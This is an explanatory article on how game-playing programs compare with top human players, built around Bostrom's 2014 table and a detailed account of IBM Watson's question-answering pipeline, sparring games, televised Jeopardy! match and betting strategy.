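# Computer performance against top human players in Jeopardy!, poker, FreeCell and Go

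## The 2014 comparison and the scales used to rate programs against people

Computer scientists have written game-playing programs since the 1950s, largely because games make it easy to compare a machine with a person. The rules are fixed, there is a winner, and champions are usually willing to play. By the early 2010s, programs had overtaken the best people at chess, checkers, Othello and Scrabble. Results were newer or less settled for four other games: Jeopardy!, the American television quiz; poker; FreeCell, a solitaire card game; and Go, the East Asian board game.

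The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared computer performance in all four games in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that might one day exceed human intelligence in general. Its first chapter has a table of twelve games, with a rating for how well computers played each one and a few lines of evidence.

The table rates computers "superhuman" at Jeopardy! because Watson, IBM's question-answering system, beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, whom Bostrom called the show's two greatest champions of all time. The table wrongly dates the match to 2010. It took place in January 2011 and aired that February.

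Bostrom rated poker programs "varied". He judged them still slightly below the best people at full-ring Texas hold 'em (the most popular form of poker, at a full table of nine or ten players) but superhuman at some other variants, which he did not name.

The table also rates FreeCell "superhuman". Researchers had used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones, to evolve heuristic functions for a FreeCell solver. These functions guide the solver's search by quickly estimating how good a position is, or how far it is from a solution. The resulting program could "beat high-ranking human players", according to the table. Bostrom added that the generalized form of FreeCell is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that no known method solves every deal in a reasonable time if the deck can be arbitrarily large.

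Go was the game where people were still clearly ahead. By 2012, the Zen series of programs had reached 6 dan in fast games, the level of a very strong amateur. Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year. Bostrom estimated that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade, but they did so much sooner.

These verdicts rest on very different kinds of evidence. The "superhuman" rating for Watson at Jeopardy! is based on one televised match, for which the book's endnotes cite a 2011 article by the journalist John Markoff. For poker, they cite a 2011 review of the research by Jonathan Rubin and Ian Watson. For FreeCell, they cite a 2011 conference paper by Achiya Elyasaf, Ami Hauptman and Moshe Sipper, who built the solver. The "6 dan" rating for Go is based on the game archive of an account named zen19 on the KGS Go Server, a website where people play Go.

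Bostrom discussed games at this length because, according to another endnote, they offer "some of the clearest measures of human vs. AI performance". His conclusion is mostly about chess, which turned out not to require general intelligence. Once processors were fast, a special-purpose search with a chess-specific heuristic function was enough to play like a grandmaster, and the resulting program could do nothing else. People had once thought that such a program would need a good deal of general intelligence because it would have to learn abstract concepts, plan flexibly, and maybe even model its opponent's thinking. Douglas Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might get bored of chess and ask to talk about poetry.

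Bostrom didn't apply that argument to the other games in the table, but it carries over easily to FreeCell. Jeopardy! is more interesting because Bostrom also reported a common view that understanding language as well as an adult does would be about as hard as building general intelligence. Yet Watson won a contest conducted entirely in English, and Bostrom still counted essentially every system then in use as narrow. If that's right, a program can win a language game with much less than an adult's understanding of language.

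### What makes each game hard

A Jeopardy! clue can be about history, sports, pop culture or nearly anything else, and it often depends on wordplay. There is no list of legal moves to search through. Contestants also race to the buzzer, so a right answer that comes a second late earns nothing.

Poker is hard because of hidden cards and chance. In Texas hold 'em, two players must put in forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, before they see their cards, so there is always a pot to win. Each player gets two private cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up five shared cards, first three together, then one, then another, with a round of betting after each deal. On their turn, players can fold (give up the hand), match the current bet, or raise it. If everyone else folds, the last player left takes the pot. If several players remain at the end, the best five-card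 hand wins.

Heads-up poker has two players, and full-ring poker has nine or ten. In limit poker the bet sizes are fixed, while in no-limit poker players may bet any amount up to all their chips. A program can be excellent at heads-up limit and hopeless at full-ring no-limit, so a statement about its skill at "poker" in general isn't very informative.

Poker involves bluffing because players' cards are hidden. A player who bets only with strong hands reveals that those hands are strong, so good play means sometimes betting with weak ones, and a program has to find the right mix of the two. Murray Campbell, an IBM computer scientist, has called board games a logical starting point for AI. In a commentary reported by Scientific American, he explained that the players can see all the information they need, which makes board games easier to analyse than poker.

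FreeCell is a planning puzzle with no opponent. The only chance is in the shuffle, and the player can see all 52 cards from the start. It is difficult because a careless early move can make the puzzle impossible many moves later.

Go also has no hidden information, but it has an opponent and an enormous number of possible moves. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Black goes first and has 361 possible opening moves, compared with 20 for White in chess. Stones never move, but a player can capture an enemy stone or connected group by filling the last empty point next to it. Captured stones are removed from the board, and a rule called ko prevents the players from capturing back and forth forever. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins. White receives a few points, usually six and a half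 or seven and a half, to compensate for going second.

### Elo ratings, dan ranks and handicap stones

For games with two players and a winner, the usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for American chess in about 1960. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

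E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A has a rating of 2,200 and B has 2,000. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316. So A's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76, and A should score about 76 points over 100 games. At a gap of 400 points, the stronger player should score ten times as much as the weaker one, about 91% of the points to 9%.

After each game, A's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that the rating body chooses. If K is 32, A gains about 8 points for beating B and drops about 24 for losing.

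The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so a rating is meaningful only within the group of players who produced it. A program could gain a thousand points by beating other programs, but that wouldn't show how well it would do against human professionals until it played some.

Go players have an older system that measures differences in strength in handicap stones, which are extra stones that the weaker player, as Black, places before White's first move. Amateur beginners start in the kyu grades, which count down to 1 kyu, and stronger amateurs climb the dan grades from 1 dan upward. One rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, so a 6 dan amateur who gives a 3 dan amateur three stones should win about half the time.

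Handicaps also make it possible to measure programs that would lose every even game. *Superintelligence FAQ* recounts that in 1997 the best Go program, Handtalk, won NT$250,000 for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone handicap. By the one-stone-per-rank rule, Handtalk was roughly eleven ranks below the child.

Professional associations award their own dan ranks, from 1 dan to 9 dan, on a separate scale whose steps are much smaller than a full stone. A 6 dan amateur is normally weaker than a 1 dan professional. Zen's 6 dan was an amateur rank that a website had calculated from fast games, where people have little time to think but a computer can still examine a great many positions. The amateur scale doesn't show how far above 6 dan a world champion is, and a forecast based on dan gained per year depends on that distance.

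### How many games are enough

Even a good measure needs enough games behind it. Imagine a program that plays ten games against a champion and wins six. Its win rate is 60%, but ten games is very few, and a somewhat weaker program could easily have had the same luck. The standard error says how far a measured win rate is likely to stray from the true one by chance. For a win rate p over n games with no draws it is

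√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 0.6 and n at 10, the standard error is about 0.155, or 15.5 percentage points. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so here it is probably between about 29% and 91%. The program might be far better than the champion or much worse. Halving the standard error takes four times as many games. If the program had won 60 games out of 100, the range would be about 50% to 70%, and with 600 wins out of 1,000 it would be about 57% to 63%.

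Poker win rates are harder to measure precisely because the amount won or lost varies widely from hand to hand. Researchers usually give these rates in mbb/g, or thousandths of a big blind won per hand. A rate of 50 mbb/g means five big blinds per hundred hands. A heads-up player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g when the small blind is half the big one. The standard error of a win rate over n hands is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the result of one hand.

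If the same imaginary program plays poker and s is 5,000 mbb, or five big blinds, the standard error after 10,000 hands is 50 mbb/g, so a measured profit of 50 mbb/g could easily be luck. After 40,000 hands, the standard error would fall to 25 mbb/g, and the same profit would be two standard errors above zero.

All of this accounts only for luck. It assumes that the games are independent and that each side's level of play stays constant, but people get tired and learn their opponent's habits. Even many games against average players won't show how a program does against the best.

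### Four meanings of "superhuman"

Bostrom's table uses "superhuman" without defining it, and people use the word for at least four different things.

Sometimes a program is rated superhuman because it won one match against a champion, as Watson did. Such a win is the most dramatic kind of evidence, but it can be the weakest. In 1979 Hans Berliner's program BKG beat the world backgammon champion in an exhibition match, but Bostrom's table notes that Berliner later attributed the win to luck with the dice.

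A program may instead win on average, over enough games to rule out luck. Elo ratings and poker win rates measure this. A program that is superhuman on average can still lose a game or even a match, and it can have a weakness that none of its opponents found.

A much stronger claim is that nobody can beat the program at all. Jonathan Schaeffer and his team established this for checkers by working out a way of playing that never loses. Their program doesn't always win, because checkers is a draw when both sides play perfectly. In poker, even a perfect player loses plenty of hands to bad cards, so "unbeatable" means that no opponent can beat the strategy on average over the long run. Researchers measure how far a strategy falls short of that ideal by its exploitability, which is its average loss to the opponent best designed to beat it. An unbeatable strategy may win less from weak players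 than one that goes after their mistakes.

FreeCell is a solitaire game, so beating a person at it means solving more deals, or solving them faster or in fewer moves. A program could do better on one of these measures and worse on another.

The table also compares programs with different groups of people. One crossword program outperforms the average solver, another scores in the top quarter of a tournament, Watson beats two champions, and the FreeCell solver beats "high-ranking" players. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a series of online notes on the book from 2014, raises the same problem with the phrase "human-level", which doesn't specify which people a program must match, how many of them, or at what price. Price changes what a win means in practice. Beating the world chess champion took a supercomputer in 1997, and about a decade later a personal computer was enough.

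A stricter definition would require a program to be better than the best human players at a stated game, under stated rules and by a stated measure. The FreeCell entry as worded doesn't meet this definition, because a high-ranking player isn't necessarily among the best and the entry leaves out what the solver did better.

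## How Watson answered Jeopardy! clues, 2007 to 2011

Three contestants play Jeopardy! over three rounds. The first two rounds each have a board of 30 clues, in six categories of five. The dollar values rise within each category and double in the second round. A contestant picks a category and a value, and the host reads the clue aloud. When the host finishes, a light comes on and the contestants can press their buzzers. Anyone who presses too early has to wait half a second before trying again. The first person to buzz in has five seconds to answer. A right answer adds the clue's value to that person's score and lets them pick the next clue. A wrong answer subtracts the value and gives the others a chance to buzz.

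Clues are statements, and contestants must phrase their answers as questions, such as "What is Ritalin?" Phrasing answers this way was trivial for a computer.

Three clues in each game are Daily Doubles, which are hidden until someone picks them. The contestant who picks one must bet at least $5 and at most their whole score (or the top clue value on the board, if that's higher), then answer alone. The last round, Final Jeopardy, is a single clue. Contestants see its category, write down a bet, and then have 30 seconds to answer. Whoever has the most money at the end wins.

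IBM wanted a successor to Deep Blue, its chess computer. Ferrucci, the IBM researcher who led the Watson project, later recalled that executives had suggested a Jeopardy! computer to people around the company for several years, and that most people didn't think it was possible. Ferrucci's group did a feasibility study at the end of 2006 and concluded that the project would take three to five years.

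*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) estimated that to compete with human champions, a program would have to answer about 70% of the clues, get more than 80% of those right, and take no more than three seconds over each. The host takes about three seconds to read a typical clue, and the program has to decide before the light comes on whether to buzz.

IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues that use pictures, sound or video, and clues that need the host to explain how they work. Watson therefore played a slightly narrower game than people normally do.

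### Precision, percent answered and confidence

The IBM team measured Watson's question answering with two numbers. Precision is the share of attempted clues it got right, and percent answered is the share of all clues it attempted. Accuracy is the precision of a system that attempts every clue.

A program can give each answer a confidence and attempt the clue only if that confidence is above some threshold. With a higher threshold, it attempts fewer clues but gets a larger share of them right, as long as answers with higher confidence are more likely to be correct.

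Ferrucci and colleagues illustrated how confidence estimates affect precision with two imaginary systems, each of which would get 40% of clues right if it answered them all. One has perfect confidence estimates. Out of 100 clues, it attempts the 50 for which its confidence is highest, and these include all 40 that it gets right, so its precision is 40/50, or 80%. The other system's confidence estimates are unrelated to whether its answers are right, so its 50 attempts amount to a random half of the clues. It gets about 20 right, and its precision is still 40%.

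On the show, this is the difference between making and losing money. If every clue has the same value, the system with perfect confidence finishes 30 clues' worth ahead, with 40 right and 10 wrong. The other finishes 10 clues' worth behind, with 20 right and 30 wrong. More generally, if p is the chance that an answer is right and v is the value of the clue, the average gain from attempting it is

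pv − (1 − p)v = (2p − 1)v

This is positive only if p is above one half. In a real game the best threshold also depends on the scores and what the opponents might do, and Watson took the state of the game into account before buzzing. To use any such rule, a player must be able to tell a 30% guess from a 90% one.

### The starting point

IBM already had a question-answering system called PIQUANT (Practical Intelligent Question Answering Technology), which four people had been developing for six years. It was one of the top three to five systems at the Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, which tests search and question-answering programs. PIQUANT got about a third of the TREC questions right.

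TREC was an easier test than Jeopardy! because its questions had a much simpler form, systems had a week to answer 500 of them, and confidence wasn't a main part of the score.

The team spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT and then tested it on 500 random Jeopardy! clues from the previous 15 years. The text it searched contained the answers to more than 90% of them, but its precision was 13% over all the clues and 47% on the 5% it was most confident about. Its confidence was therefore somewhat informative, but if all clues had been worth the same amount, it would have lost money even on that 5%.

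OpenEphyra, an open-source system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, did no better. It had answered 45% of one year's TREC questions correctly with the help of a live web search, but its accuracy on Jeopardy! clues was below 15%. Ferrucci and colleagues deliberately put little work into adapting either system and acknowledged that more tuning would have helped, but both systems fell far short of 80% precision when answering 70% of clues.

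The team also tried two simpler approaches. One was a text search that used the clue's words as a query and the titles of the documents it found as answers. It did fairly well when it had to answer every clue, but its precision was hardly better on the clues it was most confident about. The other approach looked up the clue's names in a database. Its confidence estimates were better when it found a match, but it found few.

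The clues were too varied for Watson to rely on a database of facts. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team counted 2,500 different types of answer, such as "country", "film" or "maneuver". The 200 most common types covered less than half the clues. Even in 2010, Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of clues.

After months of trying to improve PIQUANT with methods from the research literature, the team overhauled nearly everything. In the last quarter of 2007 it settled on a new architecture, DeepQA, on which it built Watson. DeepQA combines more than 100 techniques for analysing clues, finding possible answers and judging them. The team assumed that none of these would be reliable alone, so it used machine learning to decide how much weight to give each one.

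### From a clue to a list of candidates

Watson had no internet access during a game, so the team assembled its library beforehand. They started with encyclopedias, dictionaries, thesauruses, news articles and literary works. Software then fetched related web pages, cut them into short self-contained passages, and added the most informative to the library.

Watson starts with question analysis. *Finding needles in the haystack*, by Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues, gives the example "Robert Redford and Paul Newman starred in this depression-era grifter flick", to which the answer is *The Sting*. Watson parses the sentence and looks for its focus, the part that refers to the answer, and its lexical answer type, a word for the kind of thing the answer must be. Here both are "flick". Watson also picks out any relationships it can recognise, in this case that Redford and Newman each acted in the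 film.

About 12% of clues don't state the type of answer and have only a word like "it" or "this" in its place, or nothing at all. Other clues contain a smaller question that the program has to answer first. The answer to one was the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations. DeepQA could run the inner question through the whole system to get the four countries, then run the outer question to choose among them.

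In the next step, primary search, Watson uses this analysis to write queries. For the film clue, the main query gives the actors' names a weight of 2 and "flick" a weight of 1.5, with no extra weight for words like "grifter". A shorter query contains only "depression era grifter flick", because the description of an answer is sometimes enough to identify it.

Several search engines then run the queries. Some searches look for whole documents that match the clue, and the titles of those documents become candidate answers. This works well for a clue that lists several facts about a person, because an encyclopedia article about that person probably mentions most of them. Other searches find passages of a sentence or two, and the program extracts candidate answers from those. If the program has recognised a relationship such as acting in a film, it can also query a film database directly.

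These steps produce several hundred candidate answers, most of them wrong. That is acceptable because later steps can remove wrong answers, but they can't recover a right one that the search missed. The team tuned the search until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. Chu-Carroll and colleagues later reported 87.17% on 3,344 clues that the system hadn't seen, excluding special types such as rhymes.

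If the right answer is missing from the candidates for 15% of clues, the system can answer at most 85% of clues correctly, however well it judges the candidates. This limit matters less for a system that attempts only 70% of clues, provided its confidence is low when the right answer is missing.

Examining hundreds of candidate answers closely would take too long, so a soft filter first gives each one a quick score. The score depends partly on how likely the candidate is to be the right type of thing. About 100 candidates pass and are examined closely. The rest go straight to the final ranking.

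### Why matching words isn't enough

Watson then gathers more evidence about each candidate that passed the filter. One effective method is to repeat the original search with the candidate as a required term, which finds passages containing both the candidate and words from the clue.

More than 50 scorers assess this evidence. Ferrucci and colleagues used the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" to show how the scorers differ. The answer is Nixon, and one passage Watson found reads "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

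One scorer counts the words shared by the clue and the passage, giving more weight to rarer words. "Pardoned" and the date match, so Nixon gets a good score. But Ford appears in the same passage, so he gets nearly the same score.

Another scorer looks for the longest similar sequences of words, such as the date. It doesn't separate the two men either, because both scorers measure how well the passage matches the clue, and the passage mentions both candidates.

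A logical form scorer compares grammatical structure instead. It turns each sentence into a graph of who did what to whom. In simplified form, the two graphs are:

- Clue: pardon (by someone, of "he")
- Passage: pardon (by Ford, of Nixon)

In the clue, "he" is the person who received the pardon, even though the word is the grammatical subject. Lining up the two graphs matches Nixon, not Ford, with "he", so Ford gets a lower score.

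Welty's slides, *Engineering Challenges in Building Watson*, describe a mistake the team learned from. Given the clue "Grasshoppers eat primarily this" in the category "Happy Meals", Watson answered "Kosher" because a scorer that matched short runs of words had too much influence. To fix this, the team added a scorer that compared parsed sentences.

Other scorers check facts that have little to do with grammar. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. A scorer that compares dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. For a clue about the country with which Chile shares its longest border, simple search scores favoured Bolivia because news reports had often covered its border dispute with Chile. Geographical evidence favoured Argentina, the correct answer.

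No single scorer dominated. The grammatical scorers were precise, but they needed a passage that stated the answer clearly, and often there was none. Word matching was crude but nearly always produced some score. It was hard to know how much to trust each scorer on a given clue.

### Merging and ranking the answers

Watson merges candidates that mean the same thing before its final ranking. It may have different evidence for "John F. Kennedy", "J.F.K." and "Kennedy", and without merging they would be ranked against one another. If the program wrongly merges "J.F.K." the president with the airport of that name, it may give the airport as its answer and lose a correct response. To reduce this risk, it also ranks the candidates before merging and normally keeps the name that ranked higher.

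The team didn't set the weights of the scorers by hand. Gondek, Lally and colleagues, in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, explained that they trained the system on about 25,000 old clues with known answers. These clues produced 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate, each with 550 numerical features, most of them scores for the evidence. The team tried several kinds of machine learning, including neural networks, and consistently got the best results from logistic regression, a much simpler method. It calculates a confidence between 0 and 1:

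f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ))

Here x₁ to xₘ are the candidate's features, β₁ to βₘ are their weights, and β₀ is a constant. Training chooses the weights that best separate right answers from wrong ones. If the weighted sum in the inner brackets is 0, the confidence is 0.5. A sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and a sum of −2 about 0.12. Watson ranks the candidates by confidence and takes the top one as its answer.

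Because the formula adds the scores together, one extreme score can outweigh the rest. Welty gave the example of a clue about the Frenchman known as the father of bacteriology. Watson chose the film title *How Tasty Was My Little Frenchman* over Pasteur because one of the film's scores was 16.2, far outside the normal range. The team fixed this by capping each score at the highest value in the training data.

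The finished system applied logistic regression in seven phases. An early phase cut the list to 100 candidates and a later one cut it to five, so that the last models mainly had to distinguish between good answers. The system used different weights for different kinds of clue, such as puzzles or clues whose answer is a date. It also compared each candidate's features with those of its rivals. For example, being a country is strong evidence for a candidate if none of its rivals is a country, but weak evidence if nearly all of them are.

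Gondek and colleagues found that the full method was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a single round of logistic regression, and its precision at 70% answered was 5.9 points higher. These gains are useful but small compared with the gap between Watson and PIQUANT, so most of the improvement over PIQUANT must have come from elsewhere in the system.

### Speed and progress

By the end of 2008, Watson had about 70% precision when it attempted 70% of clues, measured on 12,000 clues the team had kept out of development. By 2010, its precision at the same attempt rate was about 85%, above the original target.

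The test sets behind the team's progress chart had more than 2,000 clues, so they provide much firmer evidence than a few games could. Attempting 70% of the clues gives at least 1,400 answers, and at 85% precision the standard error is about one percentage point. But the tests measured only question answering and left out the race to the buzzer, the betting and the choice of clues. Past winners had also set a high standard, with 85% to 95% precision on the clues they managed to buzz in on.

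The choice of test clues may also have slightly inflated Watson's results. The team picked clues at random from past shows to avoid favouring those that suited the program. Ferrucci recalled that when one researcher sorted them by date, Watson did worse on those written after 2002, when the show had made its clues quirkier and funnier. A televised match would presumably use the newer style.

Progress slowed as the team ran out of easy problems. Some of the remaining clues depended on an unstated link. One described a man who, on hearing that George Mallory's body had been found, told reporters he still thought he was first. To answer "Edmund Hillary", Watson had to identify the link as Mount Everest. Other problems were so specialised that fixing them helped with very few clues.

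The team improved Watson mostly by large-scale trial and error. It ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, averaging about 2,000 hours of processor time each. Slides by Ferrucci (2010), also titled *Building Watson*, give a total of more than 8,000 after four years. The team reran the whole system every two weeks and kept a new component only if it improved the overall result. An algorithm with impressive published results could add very little when combined with the others.

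In 2008 Watson took two hours to answer a single clue on one processor. The work is easy to divide, because different processors can examine different candidates and passages at the same time. Two hours is 7,200 seconds, so 2,500 processor cores sharing the work perfectly would take about 2.9 seconds. The team ran Watson on more than 2,500 cores and cut the time to between three and five seconds.

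That was still a little slower than the original three-second target. In 2010, Watson answered more than 85% of clues within five seconds. The later hardware had 2,880 cores in 90 servers, and Ferrucci said it answered in two to six seconds. By late 2010, according to a Computing Community Consortium report (2011) on a talk by Ferrucci, Watson was consistently performing in the range of past Jeopardy! winners.

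### Testing the design on other questions

The IBM team tuned DeepQA for three years on Jeopardy!. In 2008, it worked with Carnegie Mellon to test whether the system was useful for anything else, by trying it on the TREC questions that PIQUANT and OpenEphyra had been designed to answer.

Without any changes, DeepQA got about 35% of the TREC questions right, even though its accuracy on Jeopardy! clues was already above 50%. The researchers then spent a few weeks adapting it. They added parts of PIQUANT and OpenEphyra that recognised the types of answer common at TREC, and they retrained the final ranking on TREC questions. Accuracy rose to more than 60%. PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, both built for TREC, had each scored below 50% on these questions.

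When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2010, DeepQA got 51% right before adaptation and 67% after it, nearly as high as its accuracy on Jeopardy! clues. The rise from 35% to 51% before adaptation is probably the best sign that the work on Jeopardy! had improved question answering more generally. *Leveraging Wikipedia Characteristics for Search and Candidate Generation in Question Answering* (Chu-Carroll and Fan, 2011) reports a similar result for the early part of the pipeline. The paper's search methods put the right answer among the candidates for a high share of both TREC questions and Jeopardy! clues.

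DeepQA needed new components and retraining before it did well at TREC, even though TREC is similar to Jeopardy!. Both consist mostly of short factual questions whose answers are already written down somewhere. The experiment is good evidence that the design could be adapted to another set of factual questions with a few weeks' work, but it didn't test the design on anything less similar to Jeopardy!.

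## Watson against human champions, 2009 to 2011

Tests on old clues couldn't show how Watson would do against opponents, so IBM built a replica of the Jeopardy! studio at its research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, and invited former contestants to play. The studio had real Jeopardy! buzzers, and the show's producers supplied clues from episodes they had taped but not yet aired, so no contestant could have seen them.

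*Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) gives the full record of Watson's "sparring games". From October 2009 to March 2010, Watson played 73 games against people who had mostly appeared on the show only once or twice. It won 47 (64.4%), came second in 15 and last in 11. In the autumn of 2010, an improved Watson played 55 games against much stronger opponents, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of the show's annual Tournament of Champions. It won 39 (70.9%), came second in eight and last in eight.

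Watson won 39 of 55 games against these champions, or 71%. Each game has three contestants, so equally good players would each win a third of the time. The standard error is √(0.709 × 0.291/55), or about 6 percentage points, which puts Watson's true win rate between roughly 59% and 83%, well above a third.

The same calculation for the first series gives a range of about 53% to 75%. The two ranges overlap a lot, so the win rates alone don't show that Watson had improved. But the second group of opponents was much better, and Watson's wins were more decisive. A player who enters Final Jeopardy with more than twice anyone else's score can't lose, because the others can at most double theirs. Watson won this way in 29% of the games in the first series and 55% in the second.

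Most contestants had little time to adapt to Watson because each played it only two or three times. Greg Lindsay, who had won twice on the show, was the only one to beat it three times. In McKinsey's *Changing the game*, Lindsay attributes these wins partly to copying Watson. Watson tended to start each category with the highest-value clue, and by the second game Lindsay was doing the same. Trailing late in the third game, Lindsay searched for the last Daily Double, found it, and took the lead.

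The sparring games are good evidence that Watson was better than most champions, but the very best players didn't take part in them. Ken Jennings won 74 games in a row against ordinary challengers in 2004, while Watson lost 26 of its first 73 games to players at about the same level as those challengers, although this was an earlier, weaker version than the one Jennings faced in 2011.

### The televised match

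Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's highest earner, played Watson over two games, with the scores added together. They had a five-minute practice round in front of reporters on January 13, 2011, which Watson finished with $4,400 to Jennings's $3,400 and Rutter's $1,200, according to Berwald. Stephen Baker, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, said Jennings beat Watson in a private practice match that month by betting aggressively. Baker's account appeared in eWeek's *IBM's Watson Ties for Lead on Jeopardy but Makes Some Doozies*.

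Halfway through the first televised game, Watson and Rutter were tied at $5,000, with Jennings on $2,000. Watson then took a large lead. It was first to the buzzer on 24 of the next 30 clues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Jeopardy!' challenge, Day 2* (2011). The Final Jeopardy category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city with one airport named after a World War II hero and another after a World War II battle. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. The mistake hardly mattered because Watson had bet only $947. Watson ended the game with $35,734, against $10,400 for Rutter and $4,800 for Jennings, IEEE Spectrum reported.

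The second game was closer. Jennings later wrote in Slate that his only hope of catching up was to find the last Daily Double. He narrowed it down to two squares and picked the wrong one. Watson took control of the board and chose the other. Watson finished the match with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

Watson's win over Jennings and Rutter is a single result, so it is limited evidence about who was better. A player no better than the other two would win such a match a third of the time. In IBM's simulations against models of the show's ten best players, Watson won about 71% of two-game matches. If that estimate was right, Watson would have lost to Jennings or Rutter nearly three times in ten.

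Watson's large margin is some evidence of its ability, but the scores depend heavily on a few bets. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned before the match that a player's earnings often don't reflect how well the player answered questions, and that a few games wouldn't be a statistically meaningful test of this. The 55 games against lesser champions are much stronger evidence of Watson's general level than the match on which Bostrom based his "superhuman" rating.

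### Comparing Watson with past winners

Ferrucci and colleagues also compared Watson with people by analysing nearly 2,000 old games. They plotted each winner as a dot on a chart, with the share of clues answered on one axis and precision on the other. They called the dots the "Winners Cloud". At its centre, winners answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. Jennings did much better during his streak, answering 62% of the clues on average with 92% precision.

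In 2010, when Watson attempted 70% of clues, it got about 85% of those right. Jennings answered 62% of clues and got 92% of those right, so the contest looks fairly close.

The two percentages are not directly comparable. A person's figure includes only the clues on which that person buzzed in first. Watson's figure comes from tests with no opponents, so it includes every clue it was confident enough to try.

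If three equally fast players each wanted to answer 61% of the clues, independently of one another, at least one of them would buzz on 1 − 0.39³, or about 94%, of the clues. Each would get to answer a third of those, or about 31% of all clues, so on the chart they would appear to know about half as much as they do.

Tesauro and colleagues simulated games with many combinations of attempt rate and precision, then chose the combination that best matched the results of more than 150,000 real clues. They estimated that ordinary contestants try to answer 61% of clues, with 87% precision. The estimates are 80% and 89% for the hundred best players, and 85.5% and 91.5% for the ten best.

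These numbers are a much better comparison for Watson's 70% and 85%. If every clue were worth the same and there were no race to the buzzer, Watson's net score after 100 clues would be worth about 49 clues, compared with 45 for an ordinary contestant and 71 for one of the ten best players. On question answering alone, then, the Watson of 2010 was closer to an ordinary contestant than to Jennings.

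This comparison is incomplete because Watson kept improving until the match and could have attempted more clues by accepting lower confidence. The human estimates are also indirect, since there is no record of what contestants who lost the race to buzz in would have answered. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that Watson needed other advantages to beat champions.

### Bets, squares and when to buzz

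Strategy was one of Watson's advantages. The IBM team built a simulator of the game from the records of about 3,000 past episodes. It used only probabilities, such as how often a player of a given standard buzzes and is right, and contained no clues or categories. Despite this simplicity, it predicted that Watson would win 72.4% of the games in the second sparring series, close to the actual 70.9%.

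Watson used the results of millions of simulated games to decide how much to bet on a Daily Double. If its score is S and it bets b, its chance of winning the game is

E(b) = p × V(S + b) + (1 − p) × V(S − b)

Here p is the chance of answering correctly, and V is the estimated chance of winning the game from the resulting score. Players have to bet before they see the clue, so Watson estimated p from how well it had done on earlier clues in the category. A neural network trained on the simulated games provided V.

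In one sparring game, Watson had $11,000 when it found a Daily Double, and its opponents had $4,200 each. Watson had answered all four earlier clues in the category correctly, so its estimated chance of getting this one right was 75%. At that level, a bet of about $9,300 would have maximized its estimated chance of winning the game. At 45%, the best bet would have been the $5 minimum. Watson bet only $6,700 because the team had added limits on risk. The smaller bet lowered its estimated chance of winning only from 76.6% to 76.4%, and would have left it in a much better position after a wrong answer. Watson got the clue right.

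On the last Daily Double of the game, human contestants in past episodes bet $2,870 on average, while the simulator's best bets averaged $6,220. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that human betting errors at this stage lowered the contestant's chance of winning by 2.9 to 4 percentage points per bet. Watson's errors lowered its chance by about a quarter of a point.

Watson was also better than people at finding Daily Doubles. They are usually in the bottom three rows of the board, and more often in some columns than others. Watson started with the historical frequency for each square and updated it as the game went on. In the first round, which has a single Daily Double, finding an ordinary clue at square j changes the probability for square i to

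p(i) / (1 − p(j))

If square i had a 10% chance of hiding a Daily Double and square j had a 20% chance, finding no Daily Double at square j raised the chance for square i to 0.10/0.80, or 12.5%. In simulated matches against the ten best players, Watson won 62.1% of the time when it worked through the board in order and 71.4% with the method it used on television.

The last big decision was when to buzz. On average, an attempt gains money only when confidence is above 50%, but staying silent also hurts a player because an opponent will probably answer the clue.

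Let G be the increase in a player's chance of winning the game after a right answer, and N the change if the player stays silent. N is negative. A wrong answer costs G, plus roughly another N because the opponents can still try the clue. With confidence c, buzzing is at least as good as staying silent if

cG + (1 − c)(N − G) ≥ N

Multiplying out the left side and collecting the terms in c gives c(2G − N) ≥ G, so the threshold is

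c = G/(2G − N)

For a $1,000 clue early in a game between ordinary contestants, Tesauro and colleagues estimated G at 3.25 percentage points and N at −0.86. The threshold is then 3.25/(6.5 + 0.86), or about 0.44, so a contestant should be willing to buzz with an answer that is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Several former champions objected when the team told them that Watson buzzed at 50% confidence, which they considered reckless.

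Watson kept its confidence threshold near 50% for most of the game. It was slightly overconfident around that level, and its wrong answers often revealed the right one to its opponents. Near the end of a game, the threshold could be almost anything. In one sparring game, Watson had $28,000 before the last $800 clue, and its closest opponent had $13,500. A right answer would guarantee Watson the win. If Watson answered wrong or stayed silent, the opponent would have to answer the clue correctly to stay in the game, so the best threshold was zero.

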